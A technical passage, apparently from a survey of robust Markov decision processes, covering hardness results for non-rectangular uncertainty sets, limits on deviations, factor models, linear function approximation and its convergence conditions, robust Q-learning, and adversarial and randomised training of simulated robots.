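Wiesemann and colleagues proved that even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard if the uncertainty set can link different states in any way. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, into a robust MDP. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a network of one-way roads has a tour that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start.

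1. Make each of the n towns a state with a single action, so that there is nothing for the planner to decide. The planner earns 1 on each visit to the home town, where the process starts, and nothing elsewhere.
2. Let the adversary choose any transition probabilities that follow the roads, provided that the probabilities leading into each town also add up to 1. This condition links the states. The resulting set is convex and has flat sides.
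3. The adversary wants to keep the process away from home for as long as possible. If τ is the random time until the next return, the total reward is 1/(1−E[γ^τ]).
4. Because of the condition in step 2, the process spends equal time, in the long run, in every town it keeps visiting. The average return time is therefore at most n. For a given average, E[γ^τ] is smallest if τ never varies, so the total reward is at least 1/(1−γⁿ).
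5. If a tour exists, the adversary can follow it and achieve this bound exactly.
6. Conversely, if the adversary achieves the bound, every return takes exactly n steps. The chosen transition matrix is an average of matrices that send each town to exactly one town. If one of these contained a shorter loop through home, the process would sometimes return early. Each of them must therefore describe a full tour.

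With ten towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case value is about 1.535 if a tour exists and higher if it doesn't. So a method that always computed worst-case values quickly could also quickly decide whether a tour exists. Without the condition in step 2, the adversary could choose each town's transitions separately, and the problem would be an ordinary MDP.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP, which is unproven. This proof also relies on very small differences in value. With 100 towns, replacing a full tour with a loop through 99 changes the value by about 0.000003, so the result might not affect a planner who could accept an error of 0.01. But *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst-case value is NP-hard for general sets.

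General problems also have more complicated solutions, because the best policy may have to both randomise and depend on the past. Grand-Clément shows that if two states share a parameter, there may be no single policy that is best for every probability distribution over starting states.

### A limit on the number of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that rectangular planning assumes every parameter takes its worst value at once, which rarely happens. They keep a separate uncertainty set for each state but let the adversary depart from the nominal model at most D times.

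In their non-adaptive version, the adversary chooses at most D states in advance, and the planner never observes the deviations. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even if each state's uncertainty set is a line segment. If only the rewards are uncertain, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the solution may be a randomised policy. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) found that computing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one reward, at the end of the process, may deviate.

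In the adaptive version, the limit applies to periods instead of states, and the planner learns after each period whether a deviation occurred. The planner then needs to keep track only of the current state s and the number d of deviations the adversary has left. With the number of periods still to go as a subscript, the update for d ≥ 1 is

v_{t+1}(s,d) = max over a of min { value of a under the nominal model with v_t(·,d), worst value of a over the uncertainty set with v_t(·,d−1) }.

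When d is 0, only the nominal value remains. An infinite-horizon discounted version works in the same way. For the machine, suppose p is normally 0.1 and the adversary can raise it to 0.2 in at most d periods:

| Deviations left | Best action when Working | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run | 75.2 |
| 1 | Run | 72.8 |
| 2 | Run | 70.6 |
| 3 or more | Service | 70.0 |

An adversary with one deviation left uses it immediately, because discounting makes later damage count for less. If it has three left, running guarantees a lower value than servicing. Unlimited deviations would reduce the value of always running to 54.2.

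A probability bound helps the planner choose D, the limit on deviations. If each of 100 periods has an independent 5% chance of a deviation, the bound of Mannor and colleagues puts the total at no more than 11 with at least 95% confidence. In their inventory simulation, a shop usually had an average of ten customers a day but sometimes had a rush of 20. With D near the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as one that knew the probability of a rush. Both the nominal policy and the fully cautious one, which allowed for a rush every day, did worse.

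The method requires the planner to recognise deviations, but the planner can't tell from a single breakdown whether p was 0.1 or 0.2. Mannor and colleagues suggest using it where there is an outside signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or where the outcome would be very unlikely under the nominal model. The limit also suits rare, independent disturbances better than disturbances with a common cause. An overweight robot deviates from its nominal model in every period, so it would exceed any small D.

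A later generalisation, k-rectangularity, allows other kinds of link if the adversary's past choices can leave at most k different sets of options for the remaining states. A limit of D deviations gives k = D+1. The planner must again observe the adversary's past choices and add the current set of options to the state.

### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model common causes directly. In healthcare, for example, a patient's genes may affect the course of a disease at every stage, so errors in the estimates for different stages should be related. Their model writes all transition probabilities in terms of r factors:

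P(s′|s,a) = u₁(s,a) w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s,a) wᵣ(s′).

Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states. The weights uᵢ(s,a) are known, nonnegative and sum to one. The adversary chooses each factor from its own set Wᵢ, independently of the other factors, and every state and action that gives weight to a factor must use the same version of it. Goh and coauthors had already used such a model to evaluate fixed policies. Goyal and Grand-Clément showed how to find the best policy, which can be deterministic, with the update

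v(s) ← max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ uᵢ(s,a) min over wᵢ in Wᵢ of Σ wᵢ(s′) v(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over the factors. The planner solves only r inner problems per round, instead of one for each state and action.

One test of the method used a machine-replacement problem with 10 states and 20 state-action pairs, described by 12 factors. Rewards were scaled so that the ordinary optimal policy earned 100 in the nominal model. When each probability could change by up to 0.09, that policy's worst case was 90.0 if the factors linked errors across states and 85.5 if errors could vary separately in each state. The state-wise robust policy earned 97.8 in the nominal model and an average of 95.8 over 10,000 models with independent random errors. The factor-based robust policy earned 100 in the nominal model and averaged 97.6 over the same 10,000 models.

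But the factor-based policy was identical to the ordinary one, so this test shows only that the state-wise policy gave up some average reward. In a six-state healthcare example with the same limit of 0.09, the policies did differ. Over the random models, the factor-based policy averaged 73.8 and the state-wise one 64.9. Neither test separates the effect of the link from the effect of the set's size, since the factor set is not a subset of the state-wise set.

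Grand-Clément, Nian Si and Shengbo Wang later proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that these links don't reduce the pessimism if rewards don't depend on the next state. Every policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst-case value under the factor set as under the smallest rectangular set containing it. This is because a next state has the same value wherever the process came from, so the version of a factor that is worst for one state is worst for all of them, and the adversary gains nothing from choosing different versions in different states. Independent factors therefore can't represent the weather example, where the link raises the worst-case value of running from 63.0 to 75.2.

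If rewards depend on the next state, even one shared factor can make evaluation NP-hard. In Grand-Clément's proof, the states are the points of a network, and the probabilities of the next point are unknown but the same from every point. The planner earns 1 for each step that doesn't follow a link. With γ = 0.5, the worst-case value is 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of points all linked to one another, and finding k is NP-hard.

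### What each update costs

Sorting is enough to find the worst case over rectangular L1 sets, but a general linear programming solver becomes very slow on state-wise L1 sets. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) introduced a bisection method for these sets. An action's value falls along a series of straight segments as its share of the adversary's budget grows. The algorithm searches over the ends of these segments, so the answer is exact and the running time doesn't depend on a chosen precision. With unweighted L1 sets, n states and m actions per state, updating one state takes on the order of nm log(nm) operations.

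In timings of single updates, the method was about 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, for rectangular unweighted L1 sets and about 100 times faster for weighted ones. For state-wise sets, it was generally 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. With 200 states and 200 actions, the speedup reached 1,500 times on inventory problems and 49,000 times on random ones. A state-wise update still took about ten times as long as an ordinary one.

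The table compares a full round for L1 sets, ignoring constants. The last column assumes 1,000 states, ten actions, a limit of five deviations and 12 factors.

| Uncertainty set | Order of operations per round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | n²m | 10 million |
| State-wise rectangular | n²m log(nm) | 130 million |
| At most D observed deviations | (D+1)n²m | 60 million |
| r independent factors | rnm + rn log n | 0.24 million |

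With few factors, a robust round can take less computation than an ordinary round that doesn't use the factor structure. General sets have no comparable entry, because no known polynomial-time algorithm can evaluate even a single policy for them.

### Gradient methods for general sets

Policy-gradient methods don't need a Bellman equation for the best policy. They estimate how the worst-case value would change with each action probability, then adjust the probabilities slightly to increase that value. But the planner still has to find the worst transitions for the current policy, which is the NP-hard part.

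*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) offers two ways to find the worst-case transitions. The first uses gradient descent with random noise added to help it escape local minima. It finds the true worst case but is inefficient. The second is more efficient but only approximate, and its error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular, so its guarantee is weakest for sets that link errors most strongly across states.

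*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness proof doesn't apply to sets defined by a limit on the Lp distance (Euclidean distance, for example) from the nominal model. This removes one obstacle to a polynomial-time algorithm but doesn't provide one. The paper also cites a bound for robust policy gradients of order 1/ε⁴ steps for an error of ε, so halving the error can take 16 times as many steps. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance* examines a property that would keep such methods from getting stuck at a poor policy, and gives both counterexamples and conditions under which the property holds.

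Learning gives a stronger guarantee if the planner cares only about the long-run average reward. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that, if the true model stays fixed, any learning algorithm with sublinear regret can be turned into an optimal robust policy. Regret is the total reward lost compared with the best policy for the true model. If it grows more slowly than time, the average loss per period goes to zero, so the learner does as well in the long run as someone who knew the model from the start. No other policy can therefore have a better worst case.

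In the two-oil example with p equal to 0 or 0.2, switching oils after the first breakdown eventually earns 10 per period, whichever oil is better. With γ = 0.9, early mistakes reduce the policy's value from 100 to 90.4.

### The case for a looser bound

A rectangular set that contains all the linked models gives a valid lower bound. Servicing the machine guarantees 70 in either kind of weather, although 75.2 was available. The planner gets this guarantee from a fast algorithm and a simple policy, without knowing how the errors are linked. Assuming the wrong link can do more harm than ignoring the link. If the planner assumes constant weather but a cold spell follows every breakdown, running earns 63.0, less than the 70 from servicing.

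Grand-Clément, Si and Wang argue that their equivalence result weakens the practical case for non-rectangular models. The argument is convincing for independent factors, where the link between errors doesn't change the worst case. It doesn't cover the weather example, where the rectangular policy does worse under both of the possibilities that can actually occur.

If there are only a few possible causes, the planner can at least check the robust policy against each of them. For the weather, this means solving two small sets of linear equations per policy, which shows that running is better in both cases. If the planner can observe the weather before acting, it can include the weather in the state. With two kinds of weather, this doubles the number of states but removes the difficulty caused by the link.

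## Linear approximation of worst-case values, from 2013

The robust methods described so far store a separate value for each state, which is impractical for a system as large as the workshop of twenty machines. In *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013) proposed storing a few feature weights instead. They assume the planner knows the nominal model and the uncertainty set, so the best robust policy is well defined, but computing it exactly takes too long. They borrow sampling techniques from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from experience, only to reduce computation. Tamar and colleagues published a fuller version in 2014.

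### Fitting a worst-case value function

Suppose the planner wants the worst-case value of a fixed policy π and approximates it by φ(s)·w, the weighted sum of the features of state s. Each round starts by computing a target for every state from the current weights:

y(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ min over p in U(s,π(s)) of Σ p(s′) φ(s′)·w.

This is the robust Bellman update for a fixed policy. The targets usually don't fit any choice of weights exactly, so the planner picks the new weights w′ that minimise

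Σ d(s) [ φ(s)·w′ − y(s) ]²,

where d(s) is the long-run share of time that the process spends in s under the nominal model. This weighted least-squares fit is a projection, written Π, onto the value functions that the features can express. Tamar and colleagues call the procedure robust projected value iteration. In matrix form it is

w′ = (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀD ( r + γσ(Φw) ),

where Φ has one row of features per state, D has the shares d(s) on its diagonal, and σ solves the inner problem in every state. If the weights stop changing, they satisfy the projected robust Bellman equation

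Φw = Π T(Φw),

where T is the robust update for policy π. In an ordinary MDP, σ is just an average, so the equation is linear and a single matrix inversion solves it. The adversary's minimisation makes it nonlinear, so the planner has to iterate.

The method finds the exact worst-case values for a workshop of twenty machines, where working machines run and broken ones are repaired. The adversary chooses each machine's breakdown probability between 0 and 0.2, and the features are the constant 1 and the number n of broken machines. From weights of zero, the first round gives 200 − 30n, the second gives 272 − 24.6n, and the values settle at about 1,085 − 25.4n. A linear function of n is exact here because each working machine adds 54.2 to the worst-case value and each broken one adds 28.8. The inner problem is also easy because the value falls as n rises, so the adversary sets every breakdown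 probability to 0.2 and the planner doesn't have to compare a million next states.

### Replacing all states with visited states

The sums in the least-squares fit still run over every state. Tamar and colleagues therefore simulate a long trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … under the nominal model and average over the N states it visits:

ΦᵀDΦ ≈ (1/N) Σ φ(sₜ)φ(sₜ)ᵀ

ΦᵀDσ(Φw) ≈ (1/N) Σ φ(sₜ) × [ min over p in U(sₜ,aₜ) of Σ p(s′) φ(s′)·w ].

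States that come up often in the simulation get more weight. The planner computes the first average once and the second in every round, which requires solving one inner problem per visited state. With k features, it then only has to solve a system of k equations.

Solving an inner problem requires the whole set U(sₜ,aₜ), so the simulated next state alone is not enough. If that set contains only reweightings of next states from a historical record, the sorting and bisection methods for tables still apply. The computation they need depends on the number of distinct next states in the record, not on the size of the model.

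For continuous states, Tamar and colleagues suggest a family of distributions with an uncertain parameter, such as normal distributions whose mean lies in a confidence interval. The planner samples next states from one reference distribution. To evaluate another member of the family, it reweights each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. It then searches for the parameter with the lowest average value. An efficient search requires further conditions, such as convexity in the parameter.

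### How the projection can break the contraction

When values are stored in a table, each robust update shrinks the largest gap between two value functions by the factor γ. The projection can widen that gap again. One example has two states, one action, zero rewards and a single feature, which is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. A weight w therefore gives the states values w and 2w. In the nominal model, each state leads to either state with probability one half, but the adversary can shift up to η of probability from one to the other. The true worst-case value is zero in both states, and w = 0 represents it exactly.

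If w is negative, the second state has the lower value, so the adversary raises its probability to 1/2 + η. Both states then have the target

y = γ [ (1/2 − η)w + (1/2 + η)2w ] = γ(1.5 + η)w.

The weight that minimises (w′ − y)² + (2w′ − y)² is w′ = 0.6y. Each round therefore multiplies w by 0.6γ(1.5 + η).

With γ = 0.95 and no adversary, the factor is 0.855 and the weight shrinks to zero. If η is above 0.254, the factor exceeds 1 and a negative starting weight grows in magnitude without limit. For η = 0.4, the factor is 1.083, so a starting weight of −1 reaches about −2.2 after ten rounds and −2,900 after a hundred. A positive starting weight still converges, because the adversary then favours the first state and the factor is only 0.6γ(1.5 − η).

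A single round from w = −1 with η = 0.4 shows what goes wrong. The values start at −1 and −2, and the exact robust update changes both to −1.805, which reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.805. The least-squares fit then gives −1.083 and −2.166, which raises the largest error to 2.166. The root-mean-square error instead rises from 1.58 to 1.81 with the robust update and falls to 1.71 with the fit. Neither measure falls in both steps, and both are higher after the round than before it.

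The projected equation may not have a unique solution. In the same example, it has no solution when the reward is a constant −1 and two solutions, at weights of about 1.61 and −7.23, when the reward is 1.

### A condition that restores convergence

Tamar and colleagues proved that the method converges if the adversary can't raise any transition probability too far above its nominal level. There must be a number β below 1 such that

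γP(s′|s,π(s)) ≤ β P̂(s′|s,π̂(s))

for every P in the uncertainty set and every pair of states. Here P̂ is the nominal model and π̂ is the exploration policy that generates the trajectory. The trajectory must also be able to visit every state.

The condition helps because it makes the robust update bring any two value functions y and z closer together. As in the proof for tables, the updated value of y in state s exceeds that of z by at most γ Σ p(s′)[y(s′) − z(s′)], where p is the worst case for z. By the condition, this is at most β times the average of |y(s′) − z(s′)| under the nominal model, and the same holds with y and z exchanged. If the states have weights d(s), averaging over next states doesn't increase the root-mean-square gap, because d is the nominal model's long-run distribution. The robust update therefore multiplies this gap by at most β, and the projection never increases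 it. The resulting approximation's error is at most 1/(1−β) times that of the best fit to the true worst-case values.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.95, the condition requires η < 0.026, about a tenth of the value at which the method starts to diverge. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but much stricter than necessary. Tamar and colleagues call it necessary only in the sense that the contraction can fail without it.

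In general, no probability can exceed its nominal value by a fraction of (1−γ)/γ or more. The table below gives the limits for the policy of always running one machine, with a nominal breakdown probability of 0.1. The last column gives the length of record needed for a 95% Kullback–Leibler set to be small enough.

| Discount factor γ | Breakdown probability must stay below | Periods of running needed |
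|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.111 | about 2,900 |
| 0.95 | 0.105 | about 12,700 |
| 0.99 | 0.101 | about 340,000 |

The interval from 0 to 0.2, which took 43 periods of data, fails the condition in every row. The condition applies to the probability of each joint outcome, so it is even stricter for a larger system. If all twenty machines are running, the chance that they all break together is p²⁰, so with γ = 0.9 each machine's p must stay below about 0.1005. The method still converges in the workshop example with p up to 0.2, because the robust update turns one linear function of n into another, so the projection changes nothing.

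Exploration can also violate the condition. Suppose the trajectory comes from a policy that runs or services a working machine with equal probability. The machine then breaks with probability 0.05 per period, half the rate under constant running. Evaluating constant running would require 0.9 × 0.1 to be at most β × 0.05, which is impossible even if the planner knows p exactly. Tamar and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty when evaluating one policy on data from another.

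Transitions that end the process are exempt, because no later value follows them. This is useful in stopping problems, where the only decision is when to quit, because if the condition holds for the policy of never quitting, it holds for every policy. But the preprint shows that the method can diverge if the condition fails at just one non-terminal state, even if the planner stores that state's value exactly.

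Grid cells that don't overlap, nearest-neighbour averages and kernel smoothing avoid the problem because they replace a state's value with an average of other values. Averaging never widens the largest gap between two value functions, so the method converges at the usual rate γ for any uncertainty set.

### Improving the policy

To choose better actions, Tamar and colleagues assign features to state-action pairs and estimate Q(s,a), the worst-case value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. They then switch to the action with the highest estimate in each state and evaluate the new policy. In practice, they stop each evaluation after a few rounds.

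If every evaluation is within δ of the correct worst-case value at every state and action, the policies' values eventually come within

2γδ/(1−γ)²

of the best possible. One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a poor choice of action can recur in every later period, and the other because errors carry over from one policy to the next. The bound is 180δ for γ = 0.9 and 4,900δ for γ = 0.98. If one-period rewards vary by at most R, no two policies can differ by more than 50R when γ = 0.98, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about 1% of R.

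The bound on policies needs a limit on the error at every state and action, but the projected equation limits only an average error over the states that the trajectory visits. A rarely visited state could have a large error without affecting that average much. Tamar and colleagues left bounds based on average errors to later work.

### Trading options

They tested the method on American-style options, which let their owner sell or buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike price, at any time up to a deadline. The state is the asset's price and the time, and the owner chooses whether to exercise the option or wait. In the simulations, the price rises by one fixed factor with probability p and otherwise falls by another.

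In each of 100 runs, the robust planner estimated p from simulated price histories and used the 95% confidence interval for p as the uncertainty set. A nominal planner used only the single best estimate. Both approximated the value of waiting with radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred on different prices and times.

The first scenario was an option to sell at the initial price. The robust policy made both low and high payoffs less likely. The preprint had reported the same trade-off over 200 runs, and the effect was larger when the planner had less data or required more confidence.

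In the second scenario, the owner held an option to sell at a price below the initial one and an option to buy at a price above it, so a large movement in either direction was profitable. The robust policy was significantly less likely to lose the whole investment.

The third scenario used the same two options, but the true p depended on whether the price was above or below the midpoint of the two strike prices. Both planners still assumed a single p. The robust policy did better across the whole range of payoffs, possibly because a rectangular set lets the adversary choose a different p at each price, so the robust planner had allowed for some such variation.

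Tamar and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98 and deliberately made the uncertainty set so large that their condition was "severely violated". They still had no convergence problems in any experiment. With p estimated at one half, the condition would have required the interval to stay within about 0.01 of the estimate, which takes roughly 9,200 observed price movements.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The state has only two dimensions and each price has only two successors, so the inner problem is trivial. The method may also be more stable here because the payoff from exercising is known exactly and the process ends by a fixed date. The experiments don't test the method on real market prices, and they don't show how close the policies came to the best worst-case value, because Tamar and colleagues had no exact robust solution for comparison.

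*Learning Robust Options* (2018), by other researchers, adapts the update to actor-critic methods, in which one component estimates values and another adjusts the policy. Its "options" are reusable skills.

### An adversary that guards against approximation error

In *RAAM* (2014), Petrik and Subramanian used robust planning for a different purpose, to guard against the errors that approximation introduces. They assumed that the transition samples come from the true model. Their method groups similar states and gives each group one value, which is a linear approximation with one feature per group.

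A grouped model assigns each state a weight within its group, and fixed weights can make a bad policy look good. Suppose a group contains states A and B. An action earns 10 in A and leads to B, where it earns nothing and leaves the process in B. With equal weights, the grouped model predicts a reward of 5 in every period, for a discounted total of 50 at γ = 0.9. The true value is 10 from A and 0 from B.

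Petrik and Subramanian let an adversary choose the weights, subject to a limit ω on their L1 distance from the planner's own weights. With ω = 0 the weights are fixed, and with ω = 2 the adversary can put all the weight on one state. In the example, the adversary chooses B when ω = 2, and the policy's predicted value falls to 0. In general, the value predicted with ω = 2 never exceeds the policy's true return, so the planner no longer chooses a policy because its value is overestimated.

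A free adversary gives a much better guarantee than fixed weights. Let ε be the smallest possible error, in the worst state, when one value per group approximates the optimal value function. The loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ) with a free adversary, compared with 4γε/(1−γ)² for fixed equal weights. For γ = 0.98, these bounds are 100ε and 9,800ε, and both are tight. They measure the loss against the best policy that takes the same action throughout each group, so they don't include any loss from that restriction.

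Petrik and Subramanian also sped up the inner problem for L1 sets. The adversary needs only the point in the sorted list where its budget runs out, and a selection algorithm can find that point without sorting the whole list. Each update then takes time proportional to the number of states in the group.

### Learning without the nominal model

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, dropped the assumption that the planner knows the nominal model. The learner can sample transitions from a simulator, but the simulator's probabilities are unknown. The learner does know the shape of the region around them that contains the real probabilities, such as a ball of a given radius. The worst-case average then splits into two parts:

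min over p of Σ p(s′)v(s′) = Σ P̂(s′|s,a)v(s′) + min over x of Σ x(s′)v(s′),

where x is the adversary's change to the simulator's probabilities. A single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the first part, and the second doesn't involve the simulator's probabilities.

Roy and colleagues add the second part to Q-learning, which adjusts a stored estimate of Q(s,a) after each transition. Translated from costs to rewards, the estimate moves a small step towards

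r(s,a) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) + γ min over x of Σ x(s″)v(s″),

where s′ is the sampled next state and s″ runs over all states.

Some changes would produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. The learner can't rule them out because it doesn't know the simulator's probabilities, so it uses a region that may be too large. Let b be the largest L1 distance from any point in this region to the nearest valid change. Roy and colleagues proved convergence if γ(1+b) < 1, with a relative error of at most γb/(1−γ(1+b)). For γ = 0.9, this bound is about 10% if b is 0.01 and 82% if b is 0.05, and there is no guarantee once b reaches 0.111. An error of zero requires every probability to be far enough from 0 and 1. In a large model, most direct transitions are impossible, so a ball around the simulator's probabilities will usually include negative ones.

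With linear features, Roy and colleagues needed a technical assumption similar to that of Tamar and colleagues. For smooth nonlinear functions, they proved only that their method reaches a local minimum of an error measure.

Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combined the unknown simulator with least-squares policy iteration. Their evaluation step can use rewards from several successive periods, and they proved the previously missing bound based on average errors. The bound requires every intermediate policy to visit every state, and its constants depend on how much the visit frequencies differ between policies.

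Panaganti and Kalathil use the same condition on the transition probabilities, but their proof requires β to be below 1/2. The condition also implies that β is at least γ, because probabilities sum to one on both sides. The guarantee therefore covers only discount factors below 1/2, where a reward ten periods away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. The limit is stricter because the proof bounds the simulator's average and the adversary's change separately, and each bound contributes a β. In the one-step version with the exact uncertainty set, the update is the same as that of Tamar and colleagues, which requires only that β be below 1.

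They tested the method on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and swinging up a two-link pendulum. They trained each policy under the default settings, then introduced random actions or changed physical settings such as gravity or the pole's length. Averaged over 100 runs, the robust method consistently did better than the non-robust methods and about as well as an existing method that averages over models. The robust method also converged when the tests violated the assumption on the discount factor.

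### A guarantee for every discount factor

Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, obtained a guarantee for every γ below 1. Their learner sees one continuous trajectory from an unknown nominal model and guards against a chi-square set of radius t. By duality, the worst-case average of v is

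max over h of [ h − √(1+t) × √M ], where M is the nominal average of max(0, h − v(s′))².

One observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of M, but not of its square root. Mandal and colleagues therefore use the identity

√M = min over u > 0 of [ M/(2u) + u/2 ].

For a fixed u, the expression is linear in M, so single transitions now give unbiased estimates. The learner represents both h and u with features of the state and action. It keeps u above a small floor ℓ because dividing by a tiny u would make the updates unstable. The floor lowers each worst-case average by at most √(1+t) × ℓ/2.

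To deal with the projection, the algorithm works in blocks. In each block, it freezes the current Q, fits h and u on one stretch of the trajectory, fits the robust targets for the frozen Q on another, and then replaces Q. The proof compares each block with an exact robust update, which contracts at rate γ, and treats the projection's effect as an error. These errors add up to at most 1/(1−γ) times the error in one block.

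The features must be able to represent, at least approximately, the robust update of every function the algorithm might encounter, not just the final answer. The two-state example with η = 0.4 corresponds to a chi-square set of radius 0.64. Mandal and colleagues clip all values to between −1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ), here −20 and 20, which stops them from growing without limit. But even with perfect fits, any negative starting weight leads to values of about −10.9 and −20 instead of zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the projection error in a single block can reach 7.6, so the bound on the final error is 152, far more than the whole range of possible values. In the workshop example, by contrast, the robust update of a linear function is again linear, so the projection adds no error.

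If the features are good enough for a target error of ε, the required trajectory length grows as 1/ε⁶, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error can therefore take 64 times as much data. The theorem also requires a finite model and fixed features that aren't close to redundant. The data-gathering policy must try every action in every state, and its trajectory must quickly become nearly independent of its starting point.

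Mandal and colleagues checked the method on a small grid where the learner has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The nominal chance of a slip was 10%, and the uncertainty set allowed up to about 19.5%. Over six million transitions, the estimates approached the exact robust solution. The robust policy did worse than the ordinary one near the nominal slip rate and better at higher rates. But this experiment stored a separate value for each state and action, so it didn't test linear approximation. Their other experiment, on a pendulum, used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

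## Trained adversaries and the diagnosis of Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, from 2017

Even with linear features, the planner must solve the inner problem at every state it visits, so it needs a usable description of the uncertainty set there. For a walking robot, such a description is usually unavailable. The robot's state is a list of real numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and no simple formula gives the effect of a wrong friction coefficient on the next state. Researchers working with simulated robots and neural networks therefore replaced the exact minimisation, some by training a second network to play the adversary and others by training the policy in many slightly different simulators.

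### An adversary that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats a modelling error as acting on a robot much like an extra force. For example, too little friction in the simulator is like a missing force against the direction of motion. The paper sets up a zero-sum Markov game in which the planner controls the robot's joints and the adversary pushes on chosen parts of its body. Both players see the state and act at the same time.

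Solving such a game exactly takes time exponential in the number of actions, so Pinto and colleagues trained the two players in turn:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and improve the planner's policy for several updates.
2. Hold the planner's policy fixed and improve the adversary's policy for several updates.
3. Repeat.

Each policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The updates used trust region policy optimization, which limits how far one update can change a policy. If the adversary had never changed, the planner might have learned to counter only that one strategy.

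They tested the method on five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and trained 50 policies per robot from different random starting points. The table gives the average reward of the best policy when nothing pushes the robot.

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Adversary's forces | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 2, on the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
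| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6, on the torso and feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 3, on the centre | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 11 | 2, on the foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4, on the feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Adversarial training improved the best policy by 7% for HalfCheetah and 8% for Walker2d, and barely changed it for the other robots. But it raised the average over all 50 policies for every robot except the pendulum, which both methods mastered. For Swimmer and Hopper, it therefore helped by reducing the number of training runs that went badly.

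To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The adversarially trained policies did better, as expected, since they had been trained against similar adversaries. In a more informative test, the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground, both of which had stayed fixed during training. The ordinary policies lost much of their reward when the friction changed, while the adversarially trained ones performed better for most combinations of mass and friction.

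The adversary also learned to push the pole in the direction of motion when the pendulum's cart was moving fast with the pole upright. The cart then had to speed up further and risk running off the track. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down to compensate.

This method replaces the uncertainty set with a limit on the adversary's force. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

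Adversarial training also loses the guarantee that the computed value is a lower bound. The tabular method has this guarantee because its inner problem finds the worst case. A trained adversary may miss the worst case, and the planner's value against it is then too high. Suppose the adversary in the machine example is allowed to raise the breakdown probability to 0.2, but when training stops it has learned to raise it only to 0.12. Always running the machine then appears to be worth 70.8, slightly more than servicing it, but its true worst-case value is 54.2.

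### Randomised simulators

The other approach, domain randomisation, trains the policy in simulators with different masses, lengths or friction coefficients to improve its average result across them. This is expected-value planning over models, with the range of settings acting as the prior distribution.

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and coauthors introduced in 2016, also draws random settings, but it trains on only the worst few per cent of the resulting trajectories. Its objective is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

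In the earlier example, the machine's breakdown probability is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. Domain randomisation favours running the machine, while training on the worse half of the cases favours servicing it.

Both methods require a list of the settings that might be wrong. Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every way a simulator might differ from the real world, so they used forces instead. Forces don't cover every difference either. For example, an adversary that pushes only on a robot's feet can't easily imitate a faulty sensor.

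### What Tessler, Efroni and Mannor observed

By 2019 there was an exact theory for tabular problems, a partial theory for linear features, and neural methods with good results but no guarantees. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) wrote of the theoretical work on uncertain transition probabilities that "it is not clear how to obtain these uncertainty sets". They also found it unclear "if and how these approaches may be extended" to nonlinear function approximation, such as neural networks. They added that the neural methods seemed to work well in practice but needed control of a simulator and had no theoretical backing.

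This diagnosis describes the state of the field. Tessler and colleagues didn't prove that either step was impossible, and their only argument for the two observations was a short review of the literature.

The first observation needs some qualification, because Iyengar, as well as Nilim and El Ghaoui, had explained how to build uncertainty sets from counts of observed transitions. Their method needs many observations of each state and action, however, and a robot whose state is 17 real numbers will almost never return to exactly the same state. An engineer can instead give a range for a physical quantity, such as a vehicle's mass, which Tessler and colleagues themselves mention. This works for known sources of error, but it gives no way to choose the width of the range or to find other sources of error.

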